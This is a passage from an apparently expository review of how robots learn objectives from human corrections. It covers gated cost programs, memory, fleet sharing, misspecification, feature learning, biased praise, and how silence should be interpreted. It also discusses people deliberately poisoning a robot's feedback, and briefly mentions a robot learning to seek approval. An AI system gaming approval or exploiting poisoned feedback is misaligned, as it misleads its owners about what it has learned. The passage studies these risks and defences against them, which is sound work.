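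The two systems differ more in how far a correction spreads. BEE uses a separately tuned model and add-on for each task, so a correction about chargers affects only the charger task. In SOP, a correction to laundry folding changes parameters that the robots also use for groceries. The equal shares and old demonstrations help protect the other tasks, but SOP leaves open how to keep adding skills without overwriting earlier ones.

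### Writing the correction down as a penalty

Keeping the correction outside the network makes it easier to inspect. Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, built a system that tries to work out why a person stepped in. The person takes over, shows the robot a better movement and describes the problem in their own words. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, then picks out the objects that matter and writes a small program that assigns a cost to the robot's movements:

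cost = gate × (correction + λ × task)

The gate is 1 when the correction applies and 0 otherwise. The correction term measures the unwanted behaviour, the task term measures lack of progress, and λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose the coffee owner takes over near the laptop and tells the robot to keep drinks away from it. The program might set the gate to 1 whenever the gripper holds a cup, then add one penalty point for each centimetre by which the cup's distance from the laptop falls below 20 centimetres, plus λ points for each centimetre left to travel. A movement that passes 5 centimetres from the laptop with 40 centimetres left to travel gets a penalty of 15 + 40λ. A detour that stays 25 centimetres away with 60 centimetres left gets 60λ. The detour has the lower penalty as long as λ is below 0.75. This is an objective in the same sense as the weighted sum, but it applies only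 when the gate is 1.

Before using a cost, the system calibrates and tests it on the recorded interventions. It sets a threshold at the lowest value the gated correction term took just before the takeovers, on the assumption that this level of bad behaviour prompted the person to act. The term must then pass two checks. Its average must be higher before the takeover than during the person's correction, and it must exceed the threshold at least once before each takeover. The second check is weak because the threshold comes from those same moments, so nearly any cost that varies will pass it if the gate opens at all.

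If a cost function fails the checks, the vision-language model revises it. After a set number of rounds, the system keeps the last version, even if it still fails. Bahety and colleagues acknowledge that the checks only measure agreement with recorded behaviour and can't guarantee that the program captures what the person meant.

While the robot works, its unchanged network generates several possible movements. Whenever the gated correction term exceeds the threshold, the system predicts where each movement would take the relevant objects and picks the one with the lowest penalty. If every movement passes over the laptop, choosing among them can't produce a detour, so Bahety and colleagues sometimes add simple movements in fixed directions to the list.

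On three real tasks, with three to six corrections each, the robot completed 61.0% of the task stages on average, against 35.1% for the next-best method. In simulation, with five to eight corrections per task, retraining the network on the same corrections helped when the scene was unchanged, but not when the objects had moved or the room was new. OopsieRecover improved in all three conditions. In a narrower test, the system received a single correction about hitting a coffee machine's steam handle. The researchers then steered the arm towards the handle in ten new scenes, and the system prevented the collision in all ten.

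A correction like the one about the steam handle changes the objective, since it makes the robot prefer one feasible movement over another. Others in the same study, such as helping the robot to close a lid, mainly improve skill. The program names the objects it concerns, so someone who reads code can see what the robot learned from the correction, although the study didn't test this with owners. Deleting the program removes the correction and leaves the network unchanged. The correction applies wherever the gate opens and the system can find the same kinds of objects, so a lesson about one task could affect another mainly through an overly broad gate. The cost functions describe only positions and shapes, so an owner couldn't use one to teach the robot a gentler grip.

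### Keeping the correction in memory

A robot can also change its behaviour while its network stays fixed, if the network takes the robot's past experience as input. *VLRLA* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on sequences of attempts that got better over time, together with the reward for each attempt, and the model learned to continue the improvement. In use, it adjusts its next attempt based on a memory of its earlier observations, movements and rewards.

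One of their experiments tests almost directly whether memory can hold an objective. A robot was told to put a power adapter "into the plate", with a green plate and a yellow plate in front of it. The researchers had chosen one colour as correct but gave the robot only a reward of 1 or 0 after each attempt. Over 44 runs, the robot succeeded more often after it had received its first reward. It could already reach both plates, so the rewards changed what it was aiming for.

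However, Shi and colleagues had trained the network for this choice. They labelled each recording of the two placements as a success under one goal and a failure under the other. The memory selected between two goals that the network had already learned to pursue, so a household preference that the training had never covered might have no effect.

The same system also improves skill. When the instruction named both the fruit and the container, success with a starfruit rose from 26.7% on the first attempt to 66.7% on the fourth, over 15 runs. The unmodified model scored 40%, which was better than the system's first attempt.

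*Dejavu* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) stores whole runs instead. At each step, the robot looks up a similar moment from an earlier run with a similar instruction, and a small fixed network adjusts the current movement towards what happened next in that run. The robot then adds each successful run to the store. On four real tasks, average success rose from 25.8% to 70.2% with the larger of two stores. Copying the nearest stored movement directly, rather than using it to adjust the current one, lowered success from 25.8% to 18.2%.

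Dejavu uses no human corrections. It decides which runs to keep by automatically comparing them with the goal, so it improves only skill. It could work against a preference like the coffee owner's for keeping coffee away from the laptop. The lookup favours shorter successful runs, so if carrying coffee over the laptop counts as success, it would favour that direct route. If the owner decided which runs to keep, the stored runs would also reflect the owner's preferences.

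Erasing a single lesson from memory seems easier in Dejavu than in VLRLA. Each entry in Dejavu's store carries the identifier of its run, so a technician could remove one run and keep the rest. Wu and colleagues argue that this makes behaviour easier to audit than changing parameters would. VLRLA's memory consists of internal network states, which have no separate entry for each lesson. When Shi and colleagues blanked the memory in a simulated test, the success rate stayed near zero, so a robot that loses its memory may need a fallback policy.

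Owners could read a memory written in ordinary language. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) describes a system that turns each verbal correction into a short rule or piece of code, which a language model uses whenever it writes a new program for the robot. A single rule could affect many tasks, and the owner could find and delete it. But as *Heed* (2026) points out, written memory helps only if the policy acts on text, and some policies continue the old task after the instruction changes. Owners therefore can't assume that the robot follows a rule just because it is in the memory.

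Memory and retraining can also work together. *MEM* (2026) retrained the network on human corrections of failed attempts, with each failure still in the network's short-term memory. The robot learned to try a different grasp height or pull a door the other way after a failed attempt. Clearing the memory would remove the record of a failure, but the learned tendency to switch strategies would remain in the parameters.

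### From one household to the whole fleet

A correction stored in a shared network reaches other robots automatically. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) treats this sharing as the purpose of a fleet and uses the robots' combined experience to keep improving one policy. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extends the idea to 96 robots. They collected attempts and received new versions of the policy during deployment, while operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

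Sharing a network between homes mostly helps with skills, since a better way to grip a mug is useful in any kitchen, but some preferences suit only one household. Most households would be glad if their robot learned from a neighbour to keep coffee away from laptops, but not if it began putting every cup on the left because a neighbour has a bad shoulder. The network might learn to tell the two homes apart from its camera images, but this isn't guaranteed. SOP also balances its training data by task, not by household, so a home that sends in many corrections could have more influence than its neighbours.

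Penalties and memories normally stay on the robot until someone copies them. OopsieRecover's programs are probably the easiest to move, since they refer to kinds of objects that the system can already find in new scenes. When Shi and colleagues loaded the memory from one simulated run into another run of the same task, initial success rose from about 55% to 70% on one task and from 65% to 85% on another. A second robot would need a compatible network to use the memory, and would also receive any bad lessons in it. Wu and colleagues leave sharing between different robots to future work and warn that experience from one could harm another.

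The speed at which robots share updates also matters. SOP's robots wait until the end of an attempt before switching to new parameters, to keep the recordings consistent, but SOP describes no separate safety test of each version before the robots receive it. Operators watching ten robots could take over after a bad update, but in thousands of homes the update could arrive before anyone had noticed the correction that caused it.

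## How honest feedback teaches the wrong lesson

A robot can learn the wrong lesson from a well-meaning person. One reason is that people push the robot clumsily, though methods such as one-at-a-time learning and StROL limit the resulting errors. Even precise pushes do not help when the robot has no feature for what the person cares about. If the person never objects to a behavior, no update rule can recover the missing feedback.

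### When every candidate is wrong

Suppose the coffee arm swings too close to its owner, who pushes it away. The robot has features for path length, closeness to the laptop and height above the table, but none for distance from people. The push also happens to lower the cup slightly, so the ordinary update rule reduces the weight on height. From then on, the robot carries hot coffee closer to the table and just as close to the owner.

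Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, use an example like this to introduce *misspecification*, which occurs when the robot's features cannot express what the user wants. They think richer models are worth having but will not eliminate the problem, because any model leaves out some reason a person might push the robot.

Even a robot that tracks its uncertainty, as in the Kalman filter version of the formula, can become confident in an objective that explains the feedback poorly, because it is only unsure about which of its candidate objectives is right. Say it has three candidates and considers them equally likely: the owner wants the cup lower, farther from the laptop, or on a shorter path. A person who wanted the cup lower would give this exact push with a probability of 0.004. For the other two aims, the probabilities are 0.0008 and 0.0002.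 Bayes' rule divides each number by their total, 0.005, so the robot ends up 80% sure that the owner wants the cup lower. It would be just as sure if every number were a hundred times smaller, because the division removes the information about how small the numbers were, which was the only sign that none of the candidates explained the push well.

### Learning less from a push that makes no sense

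In the standard model of how people push a robot, a number β sets how closely their pushes follow their preferences. At β = 0 people push at random, and as β grows their pushes get closer to perfect. Designers normally fix β in advance. As a remedy, Bobu and colleagues estimate it from each push and treat a low value as a warning that none of the candidate objectives explains what the person did.

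Estimating β and the weights together takes too long for a moving arm, so they use a shortcut based on effort. People rarely push harder than they need to. The robot therefore works out how the push changed the features it knows about, and then finds the gentlest push that would have made the same changes:

β = k / 2λ(‖actual push‖² − ‖gentlest push‖²)

Here k is the number of dimensions in a push, and λ sets how much people mind the effort. Suppose the owner pushes sideways with 10 units of force and downwards with 2. If the robot's model includes only height, the smallest push with the same effect on height is 2 units straight down, and the difference in brackets is 104 − 4 = 100. An owner who wanted the cup lower might push down with 10 units and sideways with 2, which gives a difference of 104 − 100 = 4 and an estimate of β that is 25 times higher.

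The robot then scales the ordinary update by a number c between 0 and 1:

new weights = old weights + α × c × (difference in feature totals)

The value of c reflects how likely the known features are, given β, to explain the push. When c is 1, the robot follows the ordinary rule, and when c is 0, it learns nothing. To find out which values of β occur when the known features explain a push, the researchers asked 12 people to push a robot arm once per run, aiming to change its height, its distance from them or the angle of its cup. The researchers then recalculated β as if the robot had known only some of those features. β was significantly higher when the known features included the one the person meant to change. Even when they didn't, the pushes noticeably changed the known features, so a robot using the ordinary rule would have learned something false.

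In the main study, 12 people corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. Ten had technical backgrounds, and the researchers showed participants the desired path beforehand. In half the tasks, the robot lacked the feature that needed correcting. In those tasks, the robot that scaled its updates ended significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one using the ordinary rule, and its weights changed less along the way. When the robot had the right feature, the two did about equally well, so scaling the updates seems to have little downside.

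Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious robot. They did not rate it any better at understanding or completing the task, which is unsurprising because a robot that ignores a push it can't explain still isn't doing what the person asked.

A longer paper by the same group, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), found a serious limit. Twelve people guided the arm through a whole task while keeping the cup away from their bodies, and the robot again had no feature for distance from people. From one starting position, the method correctly found that no candidate objective explained the demonstrations. From another, some of the paths that avoided the person also kept well clear of the laptop, and one of these led the robot to infer with high confidence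 that the person cared about the laptop. Such a robot would seem to have understood until someone moved the laptop or sat in a different chair. Pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence, because other people had passed close to the laptop, but an owner who always sits in the same place would not provide that variety. More expressive objectives also make the problem harder to detect, since some combination of features will nearly always fit a single push.

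The method also cannot distinguish a missing feature from a person who pushes in a way the model doesn't predict. Someone with a tremor may push inefficiently even when the robot has the relevant features, and the robot would then discount corrections it could have interpreted. The group acknowledges the ambiguity in general but did not test people with unsteady hands.

When a robot sharing a task with a person can't explain a push, the 2020 paper suggests that it could stop and ask. For an assistive robot working close to someone, the paper suggests that dismissing the correction and carrying on may be appropriate. Dismissing it seems wrong in the group's own example, where the owner pushes a hot cup away from their body. The robot would learn nothing false about tables, but it would come just as close next time. Asking takes time, but a push that the robot can't explain may well be about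 safety.

### Teaching the robot the feature it lacks

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) presents a method, FERL, in which the robot requests *feature traces* when its estimate of β is low. These are short movements along which the missing quantity steadily falls. To teach closeness to the laptop, the person places the arm above the laptop and moves the arm away until they are comfortable with the distance, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

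A small neural network learns the feature by comparing positions. Each earlier position in a trace should score higher than each later one. The starting points should all score about the same, and so should the end points. Just ten traces, with 20 positions each, yield 1,990 comparisons in total. The robot adds the new feature with a weight of 0, then goes back to the push it had failed to interpret, which can now change that weight.

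FERL needed less input from people than learning from full demonstrations did, and the objectives it learned generalised better. But its network had trouble when given both object positions and gripper orientation, because it picked up accidental correlations between them. The researchers gave it one or the other, depending on the feature, but a robot in a kitchen would have no way to tell which to use. A later extension, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), also let people teach features one at a time before the robot learned any objective.

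*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) replaced the traces with ordinary sentences. Its system, FLEX, gives the user's remark and the current list of features to a language model, which can edit the list. If the owner says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model first checks whether an existing feature covers the complaint. If none does, it names a new one and writes the code to compute it. It then looks for a broader intention behind the remark and may widen the feature from laptops to all electronics. Finally, it removes features that seem irrelevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl. The robot still learns the weights from demonstrations.

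The researchers compared FLEX with three simpler systems on a nine-by-nine grid, where a simulated robot had to avoid things like hot appliances. ALGAE can only add features, while MFE starts with a very long list of features and only removes them. The third system prompts the language model to rewrite the whole list in one step. Scores range from 0 for the worst possible behaviour to 1 for the best.

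| Edits needed | Add only | Widen only | Remove only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| MFE | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One-step rewrite | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In a second test, more relevant to a robot that learns for months, a simulated arm received five corrections in a row, and the objects on the table changed between corrections. FLEX learned the right objective after one or two corrections and kept it. The other systems got worse as corrections accumulated, because they added features that had only seemed to matter. Honest feedback can therefore degrade an objective if the robot has no way to discard or revise the features it has added.

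Twelve people, five of them new to robots, then typed their own corrections. They rated FLEX significantly above ALGAE for understanding their intent and for avoiding unintended consequences. The difference between FLEX and MFE was significant only for understanding. They watched the robot in simulation because some of the competing systems made the arm move erratically. The researchers later applied the same corrections to a real arm, using demonstrations that experts had recorded.

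FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, which its developers say fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. Those are the preferences an owner most needs to teach, such as always putting the cup on the left because of a bad shoulder. FLEX also ignores information about degree, so "even further away" has no effect if the robot already has the feature. The removal step is also risky, because a language model that hears a complaint about a laptop might judge distance from people irrelevant and delete it. It would be sensible to block such edits to any feature that protects people.

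Moving the object instead of the arm avoids some of the guesswork about what a correction refers to. Ngui and colleagues built their system on FERL and used a virtual robot, so no one has to give feature traces by holding the real arm in places it should avoid. FERL could not learn properly from moved objects because it had too little information about the scene. The model that performed best describes each object by its position relative to the gripper, so shifting the laptop to the left is represented the same way as shifting the arm to the right.

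The researchers also taught a preference that depends on an object's state, which was to avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup but not a closed one. They gave equal numbers of traces with open and closed cups, and labelled the closed-cup traces as showing no preference. FERL learned the same feature for both cups. Two models that represent the scene as a network of objects came close to zero error for the closed cup, though in other tests they marked too wide an area around the laptop as forbidden. These results depended on the researchers entering by hand which objects were open, fragile or hot. If nobody has listed the property that matters, the robot has the same misspecification problem as before.

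### Praise that comes too easily

Even a robot with every relevant feature depends on people reporting what they think. Engineers need to decide whether the robot should ask for ratings or wait for people to volunteer them, and a study from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) suggests that this choice affects how useful the answers are. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) first reviewed research from 2020 to 2025 on robots that learn from human feedback. They screened 199 records and kept the 20 that tested real people and measured how person and robot affected each other.

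The evidence in those 20 papers is limited. The review cites ten pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants and five larger studies, whose participants did not represent the robots' intended users. Researchers most often measured feedback by counting it. Only one paper evaluated the timing of feedback, two evaluated its correctness, and one evaluated whether people felt safe.

Coroiu and colleagues then ran a virtual-reality experiment with people from two DLR sites. Each participant sorted coloured objects in a simulated workshop while a humanoid robot brought and removed crates, crossing paths with two other robots. Participants used a pop-up to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on whether the robot had kept "sufficient distance to other actors". For 21 people, the pop-up appeared after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. The other 23 opened it whenever they wanted.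 Everyone later filled in a questionnaire about how safe they had felt.

People asked on a schedule gave more answers than people who chose when to answer, 9.22 on average against 5.24, with no clear difference in mental effort. Their answers were also more favourable, 93% positive against 78%. But their share of positive answers had almost no connection with how safe they said they felt afterwards, while among people who chose when to answer, those who had felt less safe gave fewer thumbs-up. The estimated difference between the groups was 1.0 on the model's scale, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 1.9, so it is probably real but could be small.

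The result for physical danger is weaker. The researchers measured how close the robot had come to a collision in the five seconds before each answer. They suggest that voluntary feedback is more sensitive to such moments, but the interval for that difference just includes zero. If a thumbs-up counts as 1 in this model, as it seems to, the estimate is even in the opposite direction from what they suggest.

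Some of the positive feedback may come from the design of the question. It appeared just as the robot finished a job, when people would naturally approve of it. The robots also stopped automatically within a metre of anyone, so the distance was always "sufficient" in the sense that nobody got hit. A household robot that asks "Was that all right?" after putting down a cup without spilling it would have the same problem. A designer who counts answers would prefer the schedule, and would end up with a robot that has high confidence in a wrong conclusion.

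People may also be more lenient with a robot they like. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) showed 14 people recordings of a robot picking up a soft toy and putting it in a goal area. The robot's face was a tablet that displayed either large eyes set low, like a baby's, or smaller eyes set higher. Participants pressed one key for praise and another for criticism. They gave the cuter robot 2.65 times as much praise as criticism and the other 1.71 times as much, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.061).

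The generosity towards both faces is perhaps more telling. Half of the recordings showed clear failures, yet praise outweighed criticism either way, and some participants remarked that the robot was trying its best. Eggers and colleagues also recount an earlier experiment by Knox and Stone, in which 17% of participants kept praising a program that was playing Tetris terribly. Too much praise can trap a learning robot in a loop, because repeating a mediocre action earns more approval than finishing the task. (A robot could also learn to seek that approval, which is a separate danger.)

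As a countermeasure, Eggers and colleagues modified a learning algorithm so that it sometimes turns praise into criticism when a user seems too generous. The change helped in a small grid game. But the algorithm measures generosity by comparing the user's ratings with a separate, correct reward. A home robot doesn't have that reward, and it would have little need for the ratings if it did.

### Scoring models that have seen too little failure

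A shortage of negative examples also affects reward models, the large models that makers use to score robot behaviour. A reward model takes a video of the robot and the robot's instruction, and estimates how well the robot is doing. Makers can use the scores to train a robot further or to choose between possible movements. *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three recent reward models with human evaluators on real robot recordings from RoboArena, a benchmark run at many sites.

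The researchers measured how often each model ranked two attempts at a task in the same order as the human evaluator. Guessing would match the human order 50% of the time. The models matched it 72% to 77% of the time for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% of the time for using tools. In one recording from the researchers' own laboratory, a robot had to lift a lid and put it down without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models kept raising their scores because the task seemed to be progressing.

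Tian and colleagues blame the training data. Failures are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect, and researchers usually filter them out because they want robots to imitate successes. To test this, they gave one of the models, built on GPT-5, examples of failure along with each task. Written descriptions of failures made little difference. Adding videos of failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding moment-by-moment scores for those failures improved it by about 10% even on the hardest ones.

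One objection is that the models lack touch and force sensing, so they can't detect what went wrong. Tian and colleagues reply that the human evaluators didn't have those signals either. Another objection is that engineers should measure the model's uncertainty instead of collecting accidents. They answer that without examples of failure, it is very hard to work out how often the model mistakes a failure for a success, which resembles the argument against relying on uncertainty when a model is misspecified. This is persuasive, but the evidence is limited because the experiment added examples to one model's prompt and did not retrain any of the models. It also implies a problem for robots in service. If users rarely complain, the company's records will contain few labelled failures, and a model trained on those records will tend to miss the failures that users didn't report.

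### What silence is worth

People often let a robot continue for a long time before objecting. Wang and colleagues analysed 7,435 episodes in which 120 people supervised a robot arm that put blocks into holes, sometimes aiming slightly off target or at a hole of the wrong colour. The participants believed the robot was learning from them and that successful runs would earn them a bonus, so they had good reason to step in. Many still waited until the end of the movement. Early corrections made up 6.5% of the data, too few for the researchers to analyse separately.

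People's decisions to push the robot also depended on more than how inefficient its path was. A model that used seven aspects of the robot's motion, such as whether it was heading straight for the goal, predicted interventions better than one that used only a measure of path quality. A robot that assumes its owner will object as soon as path quality drops will therefore read too much into periods when the owner doesn't intervene.

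How much silence means depends on how likely an unhappy person is to object. Call that probability *q*, and suppose the robot starts out thinking that its behaviour is as likely to be fine as not. If satisfied people never object, then after *n* silent runs

probability that the behaviour is fine = 1 / (1 + (1 − *q*)ⁿ)

With an outspoken owner whose *q* is 0.9, two mornings without an objection raise the probability to 99%. With someone whose *q* is 0.1, they raise it only to 55%. If the person can't object at all, it stays at 50% however many mornings go by. A robot that assumes a *q* of 0.9 when the person's is 0.1 is dangerous because it becomes almost certain on almost no evidence. A system that records every uncorrected run as a success makes a more extreme assumption, because it treats *q* as 1.

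Bajcsy and colleagues' original formula avoids this mistake because it learns nothing when nobody pushes. Researchers are not always so careful. Of the 48 people who finished the session in the DLR experiment, the researchers excluded four for giving no feedback. That is understandable in a study of feedback, but those four had also filled in the safety questionnaire, and comparing their answers with everyone else's would have given some idea of what their silence meant.

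Some care residents may have a very low *q*. A person with advanced dementia may not connect the robot's behaviour with a button or a phrase, someone who has had a stroke may be unable to speak or push, and a resident who depends on staff for everything may not want to seem difficult. Nobody has measured how large the effect is, because the participants in these experiments could mostly push, type or press a key easily. The robot may also learn little when such a resident does object, since the standard formula changes the weights only slightly after a weak push, and Bobu and colleagues' method may treat an unsteady one as unexplained. Asking more often might not fix this, because the scheduled answers at the DLR were so favourable. A robot in a care home would need a separate estimate of *q* for each resident, probably supplied by a nurse or relative who knows how that person shows discomfort.

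## People who mislead the robot on purpose

People who push a robot clumsily or stay silent usually still want it to get things right, but others push it to amuse themselves or to make it work more slowly. A robot that learns from every push will learn from those pushes too.

### Who interferes with robots, and why

Researchers had a remotely operated robot called Robovie 2 patrol a shopping complex in Osaka. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, the robot asked anyone in its way to step aside and moved off in the opposite direction if they didn't. Children blocked it on purpose, especially in unsupervised groups. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) also reports insults, kicks and punches. A child can steer a robot that turns round whenever someone blocks it, even if the robot learns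 nothing.

Young adults do this too. *Too good to be true* (2024) describes a robot that offered gifts to people at a university who didn't know they were in a study. Several stole from it or handled it roughly. When the robot asked them to stop, some did, but others laughed and carried on, sometimes until an experimenter stepped in. Nobody treated the humans in the same study this way.

Delivery robots give a rough idea of how often people mistreat robots on purpose. According to the chief executive of Kiwibot, whose robots delivered food on the Berkeley campus, about 1,600 of the first 80,000 deliveries (2%) involved vandalism (Wilkins, *Bot Bashing*). In Philadelphia, people sat on and kicked Uber Eats robots, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that someone wrote "DESTROY ME PLZ" on one.

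Workers have more lasting motives. In MIT Technology Review's *Robo-Sabotage Is Surprisingly Common* (2015), Matt Beane, then a doctoral student at MIT, described three hospitals that used delivery robots and did not fill similar jobs when people left. Some workers kicked the robots or hit them with a baseball bat, but much of the sabotage was quieter. Workers hid robots in the basement, covered their sensors, moved them off their routes or walked slowly in front of them. Quiet sabotage is more worrying for a robot that learns, because a worker moving it off its route looks much like one correcting the route.

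Some people who interfere with robots are sincere. Wilkins (2026), in *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot*, reported on a retired professor who was protesting against the robots in her neighbourhood. *Robot Vandalism* (2026) examines three cases of destruction, including the burning of Waymo's driverless cars in Los Angeles, and argues that some such acts are political. A robot that learned from a blockade might infer that people dislike the route, when the protester objects to the robot being there at all. This is another case of misspecification, because the robot has no feature that represents its own absence.

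At home, the person misleading the robot may be a partner or relative. Winkle and Mulvihill (2024), in *Anticipating the Use of Robots in Domestic Abuse*, classify the ways an abuser could use a robot. According to the summary of their work in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), an abuser could act or spy through the robot, or damage one that the victim cherishes. Learning from feedback would add a less visible method, because the abuser could teach the robot to behave in a way that harms the victim even when the abuser is absent. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a study of home healthcare robots, warns that users may not know when a relative has changed the settings, and may follow the robot's advice even if they do know.

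An outsider can mislead a robot without touching it if its maker collects feedback remotely. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) built a language-and-image model that learns from users' replies. Its success rate at a picture-selection game rose from 31% to 82%, but they warn that a malicious user could corrupt a naive version by encouraging harmful answers. A robot that learns from spoken praise and complaints would have the same weakness, and the corrupted behavior would spread to other homes through a shared network.

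These accounts show how people treat robots, but none involves a robot that revised its objective after being kicked or blocked. The effect on a learning robot has to be inferred from the update formula.

### A hostile push in the formula

The formula adds the effect of each push to the old weights, whoever gave it. In the earlier example, the owner's push lowered the weight on closeness to the laptop from 0 to −0.2. If a child then pushes the arm towards the laptop and changes the feature total by the same amount in the other direction, the weight returns to 0 and the owner's lesson is gone. Five such pushes would leave it at +0.8, and the robot would now prefer to be near the laptop. (In practice the robot replans after each push, so equal forces needn't produce exactly equal changes.)

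A kick that has nothing to do with laptops also counts, because the robot learns from whichever features the force happens to change.

The protections against honest mistakes help only partly against people who mislead the robot on purpose. Bobu and colleagues' method discounts pushes that the robot's known features don't explain, so it should discount many random kicks. But it would give full weight to a deliberate push straight towards the laptop, because that push is efficient and those features explain it easily.

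Years of good feedback don't protect the robot either. The push formula keeps no record of past pushes, so a shove moves a weight as far in the robot's fifth year as on its first day. The Kalman filter version should resist more as its uncertainty falls, but it would then also be slower to follow an owner whose needs have changed. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) works out how many false preferences an attacker with full knowledge of the system needs to impose a chosen behaviour. The number depends partly on how much honest data the learner already has and, when the learner must stay close to a reference policy, also on how far the attacker's target lies from that policy.

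No published experiment seems to have tested hostile corrections to a physical robot's objective, which is a large gap given how often people interfere with robots in public. The closest is the experiment in *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (2019), in which people tried to make a robot arm fail at tasks such as grasping. The robot used their interference to learn more robust grasps. It could do this because its objective stayed fixed, so a dropped object still counted as a failure. A hostile correction tries to change the objective that the robot uses to judge failure.

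### Limits on what feedback can change

The simplest defence is to cap how much one correction can change a weight. In the coffee robot's first score, *w* is the penalty weight for crossing the laptop, and the robot takes the detour once *w* passes about 1.33. Suppose each of the owner's pushes raises *w* by 0.5, and the owner stops pushing as soon as the robot takes the detour. Suppose also that a teenager's hard shove lowers *w* by 2.

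| | No cap | Cap of 0.25 | Cap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's pushes to get the detour | 3 | 6 | 14 |
| *w* at that point | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| *w* after one hard shove | −0.5 | 1.25 | 1.3 |
| Owner's pushes to repair one shove | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Owner's pushes to repair five shoves | 20 | 5 | 5 |

Even with a cap on how much each push can change the robot's objective, a single shove sends the coffee back over the laptop, because the owner stopped correcting the robot just past the point where its behavior switched. The cap mainly makes the damage easier to repair, since one honest push now offsets one hostile push, however hard it was. It also slows learning for everyone. In this example, the tighter cap more than doubles the owner's work compared with the looser one and makes repairs no easier. The cap has to apply to a whole contact, because the formula updates at every timestep and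 a long push could otherwise exceed the limit.

Someone who keeps pushing can still get their way, so a designer might also limit the total change per day. If *w* can move by at most 0.2 a day, a visitor who stays for one afternoon can do little harm, but the owner has to wait seven days for the detour however often they push. If the robot adds up all movement in either direction, a child can use up the day's allowance at breakfast and leave the owner unable to change *w* until the next day. If it counts only the net change since the morning, the owner can still push *w* back. Neither version stops a patient person who lives in the house, because they can move *w* a little every day.

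Slow learning is more acceptable if the robot still yields to a push and takes the detour immediately, delaying only the lasting change to its objective. A designer could, for example, hold every change for a week and adopt it only if similar corrections came on several different days. That would filter out most visitors' corrections. But if the robot keeps brushing against its owner's sore arm, the owner would have to push it away all week, which a frail person may not manage. A waiting period also works much better if someone can see which changes are pending, which is easy for a written rule and hard for a change to a network's parameters.

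Making a robot learn caution faster than boldness protects people from being hit, but it also helps a worker who wants the robot slow or out of the way to mislead it. In a hospital, a robot that has learned to wait for everyone may deliver medicine late.

Another option is to fix some settings so that feedback can't change them, such as the robot's maximum speed near people and its minimum distance from them. But the maker has to choose these settings before knowing the household, and a person who can't stretch out an arm may need a cup brought closer than the minimum distance allows. Someone then needs another way to change the setting, which an abuser may also be able to use. Fixed limits also don't prevent harm done by ordinary movements, such as putting a walking stick on a shelf too high for its owner to reach.

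The robot could also stop learning when abuse seems likely. Brščić and colleagues built a statistical model of when children abuse a robot and combined it with a simulator of pedestrian movement, so that their robot could leave before the abuse began. This reduced abuse in a real shopping mall. A learning robot could use such a prediction to ignore pushes for a while, but it would also ignore a child who pushed it because they really wanted it to move away.

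### Deciding whose feedback counts

All these limits slow down honest and hostile people alike. If the robot knew who was pushing, it could restrict only the people it had reason to distrust. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn a trust value for each person along with the objective. People compare two examples of behaviour, A and B, and the model assumes that

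probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^(−trust × (score of A − score of B)))

Suppose A is better by 2 points. Someone with a trust value of 1 should choose A 88% of the time. Someone with a value of 0 chooses at random, so the method learns almost nothing from their answers. Someone with a value of −1 should choose A only 12% of the time, so the method learns from the reverse of their answers.

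In simulations with three reliable people and one hostile one, the method found the right objective in all 200 runs, but with one reliable person and three hostile ones, it found the wrong objective in all 200. With ten simulated people, it was right about 99% of the time when reliable people outnumbered hostile ones, and close to chance when the numbers were equal. The method has to rely on the majority to distinguish the right objective from its reverse, because reversing every score and every trust value in the formula leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

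A couple living together has no majority, so if one partner is abusive, the method does no better than guessing. An abuser who gives most of the feedback could make the result worse.

The successful runs also began with a blank objective. When Hosseini and colleagues started from a large random objective instead, the method was right in only 36% of runs with three reliable people and one hostile person, because it rates people by whether they agree with its current objective. A robot in service already has an objective. A good factory objective would probably help the robot recognise hostile users, but one that somebody had already corrupted might make it distrust honest users.

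Reversing feedback is riskier for a robot arm than for a simulated learner. A child who has shoved the arm for fun all week may later push it away because it is hurting them, and a robot that reversed the push would learn to come closer. Ignoring feedback from distrusted people seems safer than reversing it, but the arm should still yield when they push it. Some people are also trustworthy only some of the time. Lindsay Ouellette, who studies robot abuse at Temple University, told Temple Now (2026) that people who call kicking a robot wrong will do it when offered $100. Hosseini and colleagues' method coped with a simulated person who was sometimes hostile by giving all their answers little weight, which would also discount the honest ones.

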